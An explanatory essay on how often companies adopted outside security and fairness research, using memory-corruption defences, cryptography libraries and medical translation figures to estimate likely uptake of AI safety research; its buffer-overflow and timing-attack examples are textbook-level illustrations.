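# How much outside security and fairness research technology companies adopted, and what that suggests for AI safety research

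## What is being estimated and how uptake is counted

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Some of it happens inside frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A good deal happens in universities, non-profits and small independent groups. These outside researchers devise ways to test models, train them to behave better and monitor them while they run. They do not control the developers' models, so for the most part their methods protect people only if a developer uses them.

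Anyone who chooses or funds such a project is therefore guessing about uptake, which means a company's use of a research result in its own work or products. Reading or citing a paper does not count. The guess matters to a doctoral student about to spend three years on one method, and to a foundation with money for one of two proposals. A method that would do a great deal of good but has one chance in thirty of being used may be a worse bet than a modest one with one chance in four. The records of two older fields, academic computer security and research on fairness in machine learning, can inform the guess. Researchers packaged much of the fairness work in free software libraries such as Fairlearn and AIF360.

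Companies do use some outside work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for independent inspection of AI companies, cites two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then addressed. Estimating how likely developers are to act on such findings would require knowing how many problems the testers raised, including any that the developers did not address.

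### Base rates and the outside view

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which something happened. The cases chosen for comparison are the reference class. If companies took up 8 of 100 earlier methods, 8% is the starting estimate for the next method, before anyone considers what is special about it. Psychologists call this the outside view, in contrast to the inside view, which starts from the project's own plan, merits and progress so far.

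People seldom take the outside view unprompted. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) described how decision makers tend to see each problem as unique and ignore past results. They then base their forecasts on plans and scenarios, and the forecasts are too optimistic.

Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who drew the distinction with his colleague Amos Tversky, had learned it from a project of his own. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, he describes assembling a team in the 1970s to write a course on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of work, each member wrote down how long a finished draft would take, and the answers clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished and the others had taken between seven and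 ten years. He also rated the present team slightly below average. Fox had known about the other teams when he wrote his own guess, which was still close to two years. The team carried on, and the book took eight more years. By then the education ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no school ever used the book.

Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast a fluke and does not offer it as proof of the method. He argues more generally that a well-chosen class of similar cases shows roughly where the answer lies, and that one can then adjust for whatever one knows about the particular case. Fox's 40% covered only failure to finish. The team did finish its textbook, but the book was never used. Research can likewise be completed and published well without being adopted.

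*Inside outside view*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, notes that writers on forecasting have since stretched the term "outside view" to cover other things. The narrow sense, an estimate from a class of similar past cases, is the one that matters for uptake.

### Which past cases are comparable

Choosing the class well is difficult. Suppose a university group has built a monitor that reads a model's internal activity and flags signs of deception. The project is academic machine-learning research. It is also a security measure of a sort, a tool that has free code and adds computation to every query, and perhaps a collaboration with someone employed at a developer. Each description puts the project in a different class with a different adoption rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It goes back to Hans Reichenbach, and Alan Hájek gave it a modern treatment in 2007.

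Medical researchers have tracked their failures more thoroughly than computer scientists have, and their figures show how much a success rate can depend on the class chosen. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) followed therapies from the first animal experiment to human use. Of the 281 therapies with at least ten years of follow-up, 5% had won regulatory approval. The rate was 1% for circulatory diseases, 0% for mental health disorders and 20% for cancer.

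The 20% approval rate for cancer therapies is an imprecise guide to a new cancer therapy because it rests on only three approvals among 15 therapies. A standard 95% interval (by Wilson's formula) runs from about 7% to 45%. Narrowing the class makes its cases more similar to the new one but leaves fewer of them to count. The pooled 5% is weighted heavily toward circulatory diseases, including stroke, which account for 166 of the 281 therapies. Without them, the approval rate would be roughly 10%.

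Who takes part in a research project can affect its uptake as much as the subject does. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) reports on 101 articles in leading basic-science journals that clearly promised a major medical application. Work with an author from industry was ten times as likely to reach experiments in humans, and work with industry funding was three times as likely. AI projects with a co-author at a frontier developer probably have a higher rate of uptake too. But recruiting such a co-author would not necessarily raise the chance tenfold, since companies presumably join work they already expect to use.

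*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. A funder with a few hundred grants is therefore better placed to use these tools than a student with one thesis. It makes sense for the student to choose two or three defensible classes before looking at their rates, because someone who sees the rates first will find a reason to prefer the flattering one. The student's estimate should then reflect the spread between those rates.

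### Why security and fairness

In computer security and fairness research, as in AI safety, outsiders ask companies to spend money on preventing harm that falls partly on other people. Much of the damage falls on customers when a company loses their records, and on applicants when a hiring model turns down good candidates from one group. Bliss, Gordon and colleagues (2020) write in *A Research Ecosystem for Secure Computing* that profit-oriented firms consider the harm a breach would do to them and routinely ignore the harm it would do to everyone else.

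Bliss and colleagues add that it is easy to check that a system does its job within the time allowed, but hard or impossible to check that it has no weaknesses. A manager can therefore see what a protective measure costs far more clearly than the harm it prevents. The same is true of much AI safety work, but less so of medicine, where a company can sell a drug once it is approved. The medical figures are useful for learning how to count uptake, but they are a poor source for the rate itself.

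One drawback of using security as a reference class is that for a long time nobody had counted how much of its research was adopted. Kafalı and Pandita (2016), in *Impact of Security Research on Practice*, looked for studies of how research had influenced practitioners, the people who build and maintain software. They listed three for software engineering in general and reported that none existed for security. An adoption rate for security therefore has to come from partial records, which makes it more important to know what was counted in each one.

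### Five levels of uptake

"Companies use this method" can describe anything from an afternoon's experiment to ten years of service. Five levels separate the main possibilities.

| Level | What has happened at the company | What an outsider can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Someone whose work the method concerns has learned of it | Citations, invited talks |
| Tried | A team has run it on the company's own models or code | Little, unless the team publishes or gives an interview |
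| Used internally | The method belongs to routine work, such as the tests before each release | A mention in the safety report that accompanies a release |
| Shipped | The method is part of a product that customers use | Release notes, documentation, sometimes the product's code |
| Still in use | The method remains in the product or the routine some years later | Rarely anything, unless someone goes back to check |

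Strictly, uptake begins with internal use. The count also includes knowing about a method and trying it, because most methods go no further and it helps to know where they stopped. Unlike a team that never heard of a method, a team that tried it and dropped it had a reason, which a researcher may be able to learn and address.

The levels do not form a strict sequence for every kind of work. A company can use a test for dangerous capabilities in every release without any part of the test reaching customers, so the goal for a testing method is lasting internal use, while the goal for a defence built into the model is inclusion in the product.

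Counting uptake at one level can mislead people who draw conclusions about another. Fichman and Kemerer (1999), in *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, studied companies that bought new software technology and then made little use of it. For each technology, they plotted the cumulative number of firms that had acquired it and the cumulative number that had deployed it, and called the distance between the two curves an assimilation gap. They found moderate gaps for relational databases and fourth-generation programming languages. The gap was very pronounced for computer-aided software engineering tools, which were meant to automate parts of a programmer's work, so anyone judging by sales would have thought those tools were on their way to becoming universal.

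The lesson applies even more to free software, because a download costs less than a purchase and doesn't commit anyone to anything. Counting public GitHub repositories that import a fairness toolkit gives better evidence than counting downloads, but it still doesn't distinguish a student exercise from a bank's lending system.

### What to divide by

An adoption rate needs a denominator as well as a level of adoption. In an invented example, 100 methods are published. Developers know of 40, try 12, ship 5 and still have 3 in use some years later. The example leaves out internal use for simplicity. The rate of lasting use is then 3% of published methods, 7.5% of those developers know of, and 25% of those they have tried.

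The same record can be written as a chain of steps, each a share of the one before:

40/100 × 12/40 × 5/12 × 3/5 = 3/100

The four shares show where methods drop out. The lowest is the share of known methods that teams try, at 30%, so researchers would benefit from considering what persuades a team to run a first trial.

The right denominator depends on how far the project has come. The starting estimate for the chance of lasting use is 3% for a new paper and 25% for a method that a developer's team is already testing. The estimate for a proposal is below 3% because some projects never reach publication. If it took 200 projects to produce the 100 papers, the rate is 1.5%. Applying the 25% figure to a new paper overstates its chance by a factor of about eight.

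In real records too, the rate of uptake depends on what is counted. Ioannidis describes 101 articles published between 1979 and 1983. By 2003, 27 of the technologies in them had been tested in a published randomised trial, and 19 had at least one positive trial. When he wrote, five of those 19 were in licensed use and one was in wide use. From these figures, a university press office could truthfully say that about one in four technologies with a positive trial had reached licensed use, and a critic that about one in a hundred of all the technologies had reached wide use.

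The measured rate of uptake also depends heavily on whether we count methods or companies. Suppose there are six developers, and each of the five shipped methods in the invented record of 100 went into only one developer's products. Counted by method, the rate of shipping is 5%. Counted by pairs of method and developer, it is 5 out of 600, or less than 1%. If the five methods went to five different developers, then 83% of developers can say that they ship outside safety research.

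An estimate of uptake is also more useful if it names the companies it covers. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum ("p doom" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), takes as a premise that without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious developers will adopt more outside safety standards than reckless ones. This is plausible, and if it is right, the test "at least one developer uses it" will often be met by the developer that needed the method least.

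### Errors in reading the record

Even with the level and the denominator settled, the records are biased, partly because people write up successes. A defence that ships in a major browser gets a retrospective and perhaps an award, while one that nobody adopted leaves only a paper. Part of the Impact Project, a large effort to establish how software engineering research had influenced practice, identified successes and traced them back to the research behind them. This is a good way to learn how research succeeds, but not how often, because the sample excludes failures.

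The remedy is to fix a list of publications first and follow each one forward, as with the 101 medical articles. Even then, the way the list is chosen can bias the result. Ineichen and colleagues followed therapies forward, but they found them through review articles about moving therapies from animals to humans, which they name as their most important limitation. Researchers may be more likely to write such reviews in fields where some therapy has already succeeded. If so, the true approval rate is lower than 5%.

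Short follow-up lowers the measured rate instead, because it counts a method published last year as a failure when the method has had little chance to ship. The Impact Project, as Kafalı and Pandita summarise it, put the lag from publication to first use in a product at 15 to 20 years. By that estimate, almost all of today's AI safety research would be too young to judge. However, the figure comes at least partly from tracing successes back to their origins, and it doesn't cover research that never reached a product.

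One remedy is to leave recent work out. When Ineichen and colleagues kept only therapies at least ten years old, the share that had reached any human study rose from 45% to 50%, and the share with approval from 4% to 5%. Another remedy is to include recent work, but count each item only for the time it has been observed. Statisticians call this survival analysis, and the most common version is the Kaplan–Meier method. Suppose that 2 of the 100 hypothetical methods shipped within five years of publication. Of the remaining 98, 40 are only five years old, so their later outcomes are unknown. That leaves 58, of which 3 shipped in the following five years. The chance that a method does not ship within ten years is then 98/100 × 55/58, or about 93%, so the chance that it does is about 7%. The crude count, 5 out of 100, gave 5%. The correction assumes that newer methods will ship at the same rate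 as older ones did, which may be wrong if companies have changed.

Estimates of time lags need similar care. Ineichen and colleagues give a median of ten years from first animal experiment to approval, but only among therapies that were approved. They could not give a median time even to the first human study for therapies as a whole, because fewer than half reached one. The ten-year figure is therefore not the expected wait for a new therapy, which will most likely never be approved.

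The last error is the hardest to correct, because much use is private. A developer may run an outside group's test before every release and never mention it. An engineer may take an idea from a paper but write new code, so a search for the original software would not find it. Public records therefore undercount internal use, probably by more than they undercount use in shipped products, which outsiders can at least examine. Interviews with employees can reveal some of this internal use, though people who agree to talk about outside research may be the ones who favour it.

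Privacy can also lead to overcounting. Among the therapies for which Ineichen and colleagues could compare dates, 49 (31%) had their first recorded animal experiment after their first clinical trial. Similarly, a university group may publish a technique that a company had already worked out for itself. The company then appears from outside to have adopted the paper, but the outside work had no counterfactual effect, because the company would have done the same without it.

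## How university security defences reached products, and how long it took

Attackers have exploited memory corruption, a kind of programming error, for more than thirty years, and researchers have proposed many defences against it. Four of the best known are stack canaries, address-space randomisation, control-flow integrity and memory-safe languages. All four are well known because they succeeded, so their histories can show how long success takes and who does the work, but not how often defences succeed. *SoK*, a 2013 survey of memory defences by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, also covers defences that companies did not adopt.

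### A buffer overflow in one example

Programs written in C or C++ set aside a fixed amount of memory, called a buffer, for a piece of incoming data. The language does not check that the data fits. Suppose a server asks for a user name, and one of its functions copies the name into a buffer of 64 bytes. The buffer lies on the stack, the region where a program keeps the working data of the functions it is running. Just past the buffer are 8 bytes called the return address, which tell the processor where to continue when the function finishes. (A real program usually keeps a few other items in between.)

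A ten-character name fits in the 64-byte buffer, but an attacker sends 72 bytes instead. The first 64 contain a short program in machine code, padded to fill the buffer. The last eight overwrite the return address, which is stored just past the buffer, with the address of the buffer itself. When the function finishes, the processor jumps to the buffer and runs the attacker's code with all the server's privileges.

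*StackGuard* (Cowan, Pu and colleagues, 1998) says this attack became notorious through the Morris worm, which spread across the internet in 1988. Each error was easy to repair once found, but thousands of lines of old code contained errors nobody had found. A useful defence therefore had to protect programs without anyone knowing where the errors were.

### Stack canaries

StackGuard, developed at the Oregon Graduate Institute, was a change to a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code. The altered compiler added instructions to each function to place a random number, called the canary, next to the return address and check it before the function returned. In the example, the canary takes up bytes 65 to 72 and the return address moves to bytes 73 to 80, so the attacker must overwrite the canary to reach the return address. Unless the attacker knows the number, the check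 fails and the program stops.

The team tried the tool on eight programs with known weaknesses. Every attack gave the attacker control when the program was unprotected, but all eight programs halted when canaries were added. Two of them halted by luck, because the attacks did not target the return address and the canaries had merely shifted other data in memory. Adjusted versions of those two attacks got through, so the canaries reliably stopped six of the eight. Two of the eight weaknesses became public only after the team had built the tool, so those tests were better evidence that it would work against unknown errors.

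StackGuard slowed programs more if they called functions more often. The compiler itself took 7% longer to run when StackGuard protected it. A small program that indexes source code took 42% longer on a large set of files and 80% longer on a small set. Cowan and colleagues considered this acceptable because only programs with special privileges needed protection, and those seldom use much computing time. They also built a stricter version that blocked changes to the return address altogether, but even its faster form made the compiler take about three times as long.

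StackGuard was easy to try because it added fewer than 100 lines to GCC, the free compiler that Linux systems use, and programs needed no changes to their source code. Cowan announced *StackGuard* (1997) on a security mailing list in December 1997 and presented the paper with colleagues in January 1998.

Engineers elsewhere did much of the work that followed. In May 2001 IBM researcher Etoh (2001) offered GCC the company's own protector in *gcc stack-smashing protector (for gcc-2.95.3)*. He had already rebuilt all of the FreeBSD operating system and a version of Red Hat Linux with it, and reported that people were using both without trouble. GCC eventually included a different implementation. Gajownik (2005), in *Pro Police stack detector and GCC 4.1*, credits Richard Henderson of Red Hat with rewriting IBM's protector for GCC, with many patches from Jakub Jelinek. By February 2006, OpenBSD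 and some Linux distributions already had the protector in their own copies of the compiler, according to a mailing-list reply by Tongson (2006).

According to its release notes, version 4.1 of the GCC compiler could add the protection, but whether to switch it on remained a separate decision. Arjan van de Ven (2006) posted patches in July 2006 so that the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, could use it too. Before the Linux distribution Ubuntu made the protection a default, its engineers tested major packages, including Firefox and Python, and found that the kernel would not build. They chose to rebuild packages gradually so that they could easily reverse the decision. The protection was Ubuntu's default by about September 2007, according to a changelog in Launchpad's *-nostdlib should imply -fno-stack-protector*.

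IBM and Red Hat each wrote their own version, so someone searching GCC for the university's code would have missed this success. It is hard to know how much the university work changed the outcome. Cowan and colleagues describe a FreeBSD patch by Alexander Snarskii that made similar checks within one system library. Canaries might have spread without StackGuard, though perhaps later or in a less general form.

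The overhead of canaries fell considerably. By 2013, Szekeres and colleagues put the average at less than 1%. Some of the difference comes from measuring different programs, but engineers also became more selective about which functions to protect. Cowan and colleagues had already planned to leave out functions that an overflow could not exploit, and GCC's protector covers only selected functions by default. Google engineers later devised a setting that LWN, a Linux news site, describes as a middle course between GCC's two existing ones. A prototype's overhead may therefore be a poor guide to the overhead in a company's eventual product, provided someone is willing to do the engineering.

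### Address-space randomisation

Address-space layout randomisation (ASLR) puts a program's code and data at unpredictable positions in memory. In the example, the attacker has to overwrite the return address with the address of the buffer, but no longer knows where the buffer is. If it could be at any of 65,536 equally likely positions, a single guess would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right, and a wrong guess would usually crash the program.

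Randomisation became more important once processors could mark areas of memory as data that must not run. This stops the attack in the example, because the code in the buffer cannot run. Attackers responded by pointing the return address at useful fragments of code already in the program. Randomisation hides the location of those fragments too.

Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) came from PaX, an independent project to make Linux more secure, rather than from a university. PaX published it in 2001, and an academic report on randomising an operating system followed in 2002. By 2013, Szekeres and colleagues considered ASLR the most comprehensive deployed protection against attacks that take over a program's flow of execution. They also describe two serious weaknesses. On 32-bit machines, there are so few possible memory positions that an attacker can try them all. On any machine, an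 error that reveals an address can undo the protection. Browsers are especially exposed because they run scripts supplied by websites, and a malicious script can read the leaked address and use it to build the rest of the attack.

Most Linux distributions had adopted only part of ASLR by then. They randomised the addresses of shared libraries but left the main program at a fixed address, where attackers could still use its code. Randomising the main program's address required a form of compilation that slowed programs on 32-bit machines by 10% on average and by up to 26%. A record listing ASLR as shipped would be accurate, but it would omit that this slowdown had kept distributions from adopting the rest of the protection.

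### Control-flow integrity

Control-flow integrity, which Martín Abadi and three co-authors published in 2005, checks where a program is about to jump. The compiler or another tool works out the legitimate destinations for each jump, labels them, and inserts a check for the label before the jump. In the example, the function that copies the user name may return only to places that call it. The buffer is not one of them, so the program stops instead of jumping there. The check works even if the attacker knows every address in memory, as long as the system also prevents data from running as code. Otherwise, the attacker could put a valid label in the buffer.

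The original version slowed programs by about 15% on average and by up to 45%. Szekeres and colleagues consider another difficulty at least as important. The tool must examine the whole program at once to work out exactly where each jump may go, but most programs load libraries that were compiled separately. The method worked well for operating-system kernels, where engineers link all the parts together in advance. For ordinary programs, the practical compromise was to give every possible target function the same label, which weakened the protection because a hijacked jump could still reach the wrong function.

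Szekeres and colleagues reported in 2013 that nobody had adopted the Abadi version in practice. Microsoft later built a relatively coarse form, Control Flow Guard, into Windows. Some of the researchers who developed the Abadi version had worked at Microsoft's research division, so this is only partly a case of outside research.

### Memory-safe languages

A memory-safe language prevents the error itself by checking each access against the size of the buffer, so the attempt to write byte 65 fails and the return address stays intact. Cyclone, a research dialect of C published in 2002, did this by storing the buffer's limits alongside each pointer, the value a program uses to find the buffer. But programmers had to annotate their source code, and the larger pointers did not work with existing libraries. Szekeres and colleagues judged Cyclone impractical for large bodies of code. They also considered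 it unrealistic to rewrite all existing code in safe languages, because billions of lines of C and C++ were in use and operating systems require low-level control.

Some of Cyclone's ideas survived in Rust, a language that Mozilla sponsored in its early years. Rust's compiler tracks how long each piece of memory remains valid, using an approach based partly on Cyclone's. Google now uses Rust for new components of Android. Companies have adopted Rust without first solving the problem that stopped Cyclone, because they can write new components in it and leave much of the old code alone.

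### How long each defence took

The record dates some lags more precisely than others. A defence that was already standard in 2013 has a known maximum lag, and one that was still missing then has a known minimum.

| Defence | First published | What happened next | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | January 1998 | Part of GCC in 2006; Ubuntu's default by about September 2007 | About 8 years to the main compiler; under 10 to a default |
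| ASLR for libraries | 2001 | Default on most Linux distributions by 2013 | At most 12 years |
| ASLR for whole programs on 32-bit machines | 2001 | Not the default on most Linux distributions in 2013 | At least 11 years |
| Control-flow integrity | 2005 | Not in practical use in 2013 | At least 7 years |
| Cyclone's form of memory safety | 2002 | Still impractical for large bodies of code in 2013 | At least 10 years, if ever |

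Only the canaries have reasonably firm dates for both the research and its adoption in products. The lag between the two was well below the 15 to 20 years that the Impact Project estimated for software engineering research, and it would be shorter still if we counted OpenBSD's earlier use. Customers waited longer if we count from the Morris worm. Ubuntu enabled canaries by default nearly two decades after the worm, and about half of that time had passed before StackGuard existed.

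A little more than three years into the eight-year period, IBM offered GCC a working protector, already tested on two operating systems. A version took almost five more years to appear in the main compiler. The code had tested well, but it became part of the product only after engineers close to the compiler rewrote it.

### How much overhead companies accept

According to Szekeres and colleagues, techniques that slow programs by more than roughly 10% tend not to be widely adopted in production, a rule often repeated in the field. They add that some people put the limit at 5%, and cite the rules of a Microsoft prize for new defences as support.

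Their own comparison suggests a stricter limit. It covers 14 techniques and variants, if we count a technique listed under two headings only once. We group them below by average slowdown.

| Average slowdown | Deployed by 2013 | Not deployed by 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| About 0% | Read-only code, non-executable data, ASLR for libraries, stack canaries | None |
| 5–10% | None | Shadow stack, write integrity testing, ASLR for whole programs on 32-bit machines |
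| 15–21% | None | Data-space randomisation, two versions of control-flow integrity |
| 60% or more | None | Three bounds-checking or full memory-safety systems, data-flow integrity |

Companies shipped all the defences that barely slowed programs down, and none of the others. The comparison therefore provides no example of a company accepting a 5% or 10% slowdown. The figures are rough, since they come from the developers of each tool and from different sets of test programs. They also reflect work done after adoption. Canaries are in the top row partly because engineers spent years making them faster, and in 1998 they could reasonably have been placed much lower. The table shows the eventual slowdown from deployed defences, which is not quite the same as the slowdown a company will consider at the start.

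Low overhead was not enough without compatibility. Szekeres and colleagues distinguish three requirements:

- A defence should work without manual changes to the source code.
- Protected programs should work with libraries that lack the protection.
- Engineers should be able to compile and replace each part of a program separately.

Write integrity testing, which checks that each write to memory goes to a permitted object, slowed programs by only about 10%. Szekeres and colleagues blame its lack of adoption on its failure to meet the second and third requirements. PointGuard, a later project by Cowan and others, scrambled the pointers in memory so that an attacker could not usefully replace them. It required changes to source code and did not work with existing libraries, which the survey gives as the main reason it never spread. Cowan's earlier defence, which became standard, had demanded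 far less of the people who would use it.

Baggy Bounds Checking is the opposite case. It pads each object in memory so that a program can quickly look up the object's limits. The survey lists no compatibility problem for it, but it made programs run 60% slower.

False alarms were another barrier. A defence that occasionally stops a healthy program causes the kind of failure a company installed it to prevent, and Szekeres and colleagues consider this unacceptable in production. Many of the compatibility problems also cause false alarms. For instance, if an unprotected library creates an object without the expected labels, the protected program may treat a normal access to that object as an attack.

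These limits apply to what runs in the finished product. AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors, slows programs by 73%, and Valgrind's equivalent makes them about ten times slower. Szekeres and colleagues still describe them as perhaps the most widely used tools of their kind, because programmers run them during testing, when the slowdown does not affect customers. A method that slows programs this much may therefore have a good chance of being used internally even if it has almost no chance of shipping in a product.

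### Cryptography and replaceable parts

Some research reached products much faster. HACL* is a cryptographic library with software-checked proofs that its code is correct. Mozilla included part of it in Firefox in 2017, the same year the main HACL* paper was published. Google's Chrome uses code from Fiat-Crypto, which generates arithmetic routines for cryptography that are proven correct.

A cryptographic routine is unusually easy to replace. A public standard defines the correct output for each input, so engineers can swap one implementation for another and run the same tests without changing the rest of the browser. The new code can also be about as fast as the old, in which case the overhead rule does not apply. The engineers who maintained the browsers' cryptographic libraries worked with the researchers to integrate the new code, and browser users did not have to install or learn anything.

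Most cryptography has a harder time reaching products. In *The Challenges of Bringing Cryptography from Research Papers to Products*, Fischer, Trummová and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts, each with at least ten years' experience in research, standards or implementation. They recruited three from their own professional networks and found the others by asking interviewees for names. Of the 20 people they invited this way, 18 took part. The median interview lasted 84 minutes. Later interviewees also commented on strong statements from earlier ones, so some of the opinions were tested against the views of other experts.

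From these accounts, Fischer and colleagues assembled a path with five steps:

1. Researchers design an algorithm or protocol, and others look for flaws in it.
2. A standards body agrees on a specification.
3. Specialists write a secure implementation, usually as a library.
4. A company builds the library into a product.
5. People choose the product and use it.

No single interviewee described the whole path, and the paper presents it as a hypothesis. It still helps show where work stalls, often at a handover between two groups.

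Academics are rewarded mostly for the first step. One interviewee said that "practical impact does not get you papers at CRYPTO", a leading cryptography conference. A researcher who spends three years travelling to standards meetings may get little credit for it. Some interviewees thought this was improving, and several did not want theorists to give up speculative work. One participant from industry thought it unreasonable to complain that academics don't do unpaid work for companies.

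Standardisation brings in people with aims other than security. Near the end of work on TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects web traffic, a body representing about 100 of the 150 largest US financial firms asked to restore an older way of exchanging keys. The older method let the firms inspect their own traffic cheaply, but security experts had removed it because anyone who later obtained the key could decrypt past traffic. Interviewees also said that companies have little reason to make a standard easy to use, because a clear specification also helps their competitors.

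The next problem is that the code researchers publish is seldom fit for a product. It is often a reference implementation, written to show that an idea works. One interviewee said his group found academic code it wanted for its library, read it and decided to rewrite it. He explained that academics compete on speed, so they strip out the safety checks that a real system needs. Elsewhere, manufacturers of connected devices copied reference code straight into their products, along with its weaknesses. Another expert spent a weekend trying and failing to install the tools of Project Everest, the research effort that HACL* belongs to. Firefox could still use HACL* because the researchers' tools produced C code that most of the browser's engineers could treat like any other.

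Several interviewees said that too few people can translate between theorists and engineers. One put the number at about half a dozen. Others said that more people have the skill, but that large technology companies employ them to do other work. To address this kind of gap, Bliss and colleagues propose public research centres and short accelerator programmes that would test security research in a particular sector, such as health care, and reduce the risk of adopting it.

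A finished product can still go unused. Tools for encrypting email have existed since the 1990s, but an analysis of 27 years of email at a large university, cited by Fischer and colleagues, found that about 5% of users had used one of the two main systems and 0.06% of messages were encrypted. Encryption makes it harder to search old mail or recover a lost account, and interviewees thought people often had good reason to object to these drawbacks. WhatsApp had a much larger effect by encrypting all users' messages without asking users to choose.

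These interviews cannot give a rate of adoption, because the authors sought people who had succeeded in getting cryptography adopted. The authors also decline to draw any quantitative conclusions. The interviews do explain why the browser cases were fast. The algorithms already had standards, a product was already using them, and users did not have to change anything. The researchers needed to complete only the third step and help with the fourth.

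### Reaction times to new threats

A lag measured from publication leaves out the time before anyone had a defence to publish. In *Reaction to New Security Threat Class* (2014), Elovici and Rokach started from the threat instead, searching for the first report, scientific paper and patent application on each of five kinds of attack.

| Threat | First report | First scientific paper | First patent application | Years from report to patent |
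|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced persistent threat (a long, targeted intrusion) | 2006 | 2008 | 2008 | 2 |
| Botnet (a network of hijacked computers) | 1999 | 2000 | 2004 | 5 |
| Distributed denial of service (flooding a site from many machines) | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2 |
| Phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords) | 1987 | 1988 | 2004 | 17 |
| SQL injection (smuggling database commands into a web form) | 1998 | 1998 | 2004 | 6 |

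Elovici and Rokach conclude that industry took between one and six years to react, but their own figure for phishing falls outside that range. Elsewhere in the paper, they date the first reports of both phishing and SQL injection to 1996, which would make both gaps eight years. The median is five years with either set of dates. They add at least a year for a patented idea to become a product, and infer that systems may lack good protection for at least two to three years after a threat is named. Their dates imply a considerably longer wait for three of the five threats.

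These figures are weak evidence about the uptake of university research, because a company can patent a defence without using any academic work, and many defences reach products without a patent. The study also covers only threats well known enough to have a distinctive name. As a rough check on expectations, it suggests that several years may pass before the first company files a patent on a response to a new threat, even when companies are free to invent their own.

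### How many defences were adopted

Of these records, only the survey by Szekeres and colleagues yields an adoption rate. By 2013, 4 of the 14 techniques and variants were in use, or 29%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 55%.

Three of those four successes are weak evidence about academic research, because read-only code and non-executable data rely on processor features and ASLR came from PaX. Excluding these and the second ASLR entry leaves ten research defences, of which only stack canaries had been deployed, a rate of 10% (with an interval from about 2% to 40%). The share of all published memory defences in use was presumably lower, because Szekeres and colleagues selected the more promising approaches for their comparison and left out methods that needed changes to source code or had very high overhead.

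However, the short follow-up lowers the figure. Eight of the ten defences were less than eight years old in 2013, and canaries had taken about eight years to reach the main compiler. One of the two older defences had been deployed. The other was the shadow stack, which keeps a second copy of each return address for comparison. Windows now includes forms of both the shadow stack and control-flow integrity, and new processors reduce the shadow stack's overhead. If those count, at least three of the ten ideas have reached a major product, although companies rebuilt them extensively first.

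These cases suggest that a new security defence from outside researchers has about a one in ten chance of being deployed within the first several years, and that a promising one has perhaps a three in ten chance over two decades. The second figure is less reliable because it adds known later successes to a list that Szekeres and colleagues drew up for another purpose. Their survey records whether anyone used a technique in practice, but not how many companies did. It also does not cover private trials or show whether a company would have built the same defence without the paper that proposed it.

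## Security tools, advice and warnings that practitioners left unused

Stack canaries protected programs whose authors had never heard of them, because the compiler added them automatically. Much other security research is used only if someone at a company runs a tool, changes a policy or acts on an email, and usually nobody checks whether they did. In some cases, though, researchers have gone to the people who could have used the work and counted how many ran tools that find flaws in code, followed advice on good practice, or acted on warnings about one particular flaw.

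### A timing attack in one example

Suppose a website requires an eight-character access code of lower-case letters and digits. The program compares the visitor's entry with the correct code one character at a time and stops at the first difference. A guess with the right first character takes slightly longer to reject because the program also checks the second. An attacker can try all 36 possible first characters, keep the one with the slowest response, and move on to the next position.

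Finding the whole code this way takes at most 8 × 36 = 288 guesses, compared with up to 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, without the timing information. Real networks add random delays, so the attacker has to repeat each guess many times and compare the average times. Even with 10,000 repetitions of every guess, the attack would take fewer than three million requests.

Paul Kocher described timing attacks on cryptographic code in 1996, and David Brumley and Dan Boneh showed in 2003 that they work over a network. The remedy, which cryptographers call constant-time programming, is to write code whose running time does not depend on the secret. In the example, the program would compare all eight characters every time and return a result only at the end. The usual rule is that secret data must not affect which instructions a program runs or which memory addresses it uses.

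The unsafe comparison in the example is a common mistake. *Empirical Analysis of Software Vulnerabilities Causing Timing Side Channels* (2023) covers 243 vulnerabilities related to timing attacks and closely examines the source code behind 67 of them. Developers who were not experts in cryptography tended to make this mistake or to write code that reveals whether a user name exists. Known secure coding practices would have prevented most of the vulnerabilities.

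Specialists who write cryptographic libraries know these practices, but their code is harder to check because it has to be fast and because a compiler can turn source code that follows the rule into machine code that breaks it. Automatic tools are well suited to checking such code.

### Tools that library developers did not use

Researchers have built many tools that check whether code is constant-time. In 2010 Adam Langley published ctgrind, a small patch to the memory checker Valgrind. Valgrind already warned when a program made a decision based on memory that had not yet been given a value. The patch let developers mark a secret key as memory of that kind, so that Valgrind would also warn when the program's behaviour depended on the key. *These results must be false* (Fourné, De Almeida Braga and colleagues, 2024) lists 49 tools that do some form of constant-time checking.

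The same eight researchers had earlier surveyed the intended users of these tools for *They're not that hard to mitigate* (2022), with Jan Jancar as first author. The 44 respondents, developers of 27 widely used open-source cryptographic libraries, were interested in writing constant-time code but did not routinely use the tools that check for it. According to Fourné and colleagues' summary, this was because the tools were not ready to use and required a lot of time and expertise. Library maintainers would not consider a tool that was hard to install.

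These developers were close to the ideal audience, since they understood the threat, wanted to prevent it and had heard of some of the tools. The best-known tool, ctgrind, no longer worked with recent versions of Valgrind by the time of the later study.

In the follow-up, Fourné and colleagues looked for the exact points where people get stuck. They recruited master's and early doctoral students at five universities who knew C and constant-time programming but had never used the tools. Of the 31 who began, 24 completed enough for the analysis. Participants were to spend 16 hours on the study for 200 euros each. In the first half, each used one of six tools to check whether ten short pieces of code were constant-time, and repaired those that weren't. In the second half, they audited two real cryptographic libraries, first with the same tool and then with a new one. All the libraries contained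 leaks acknowledged in their own documentation.

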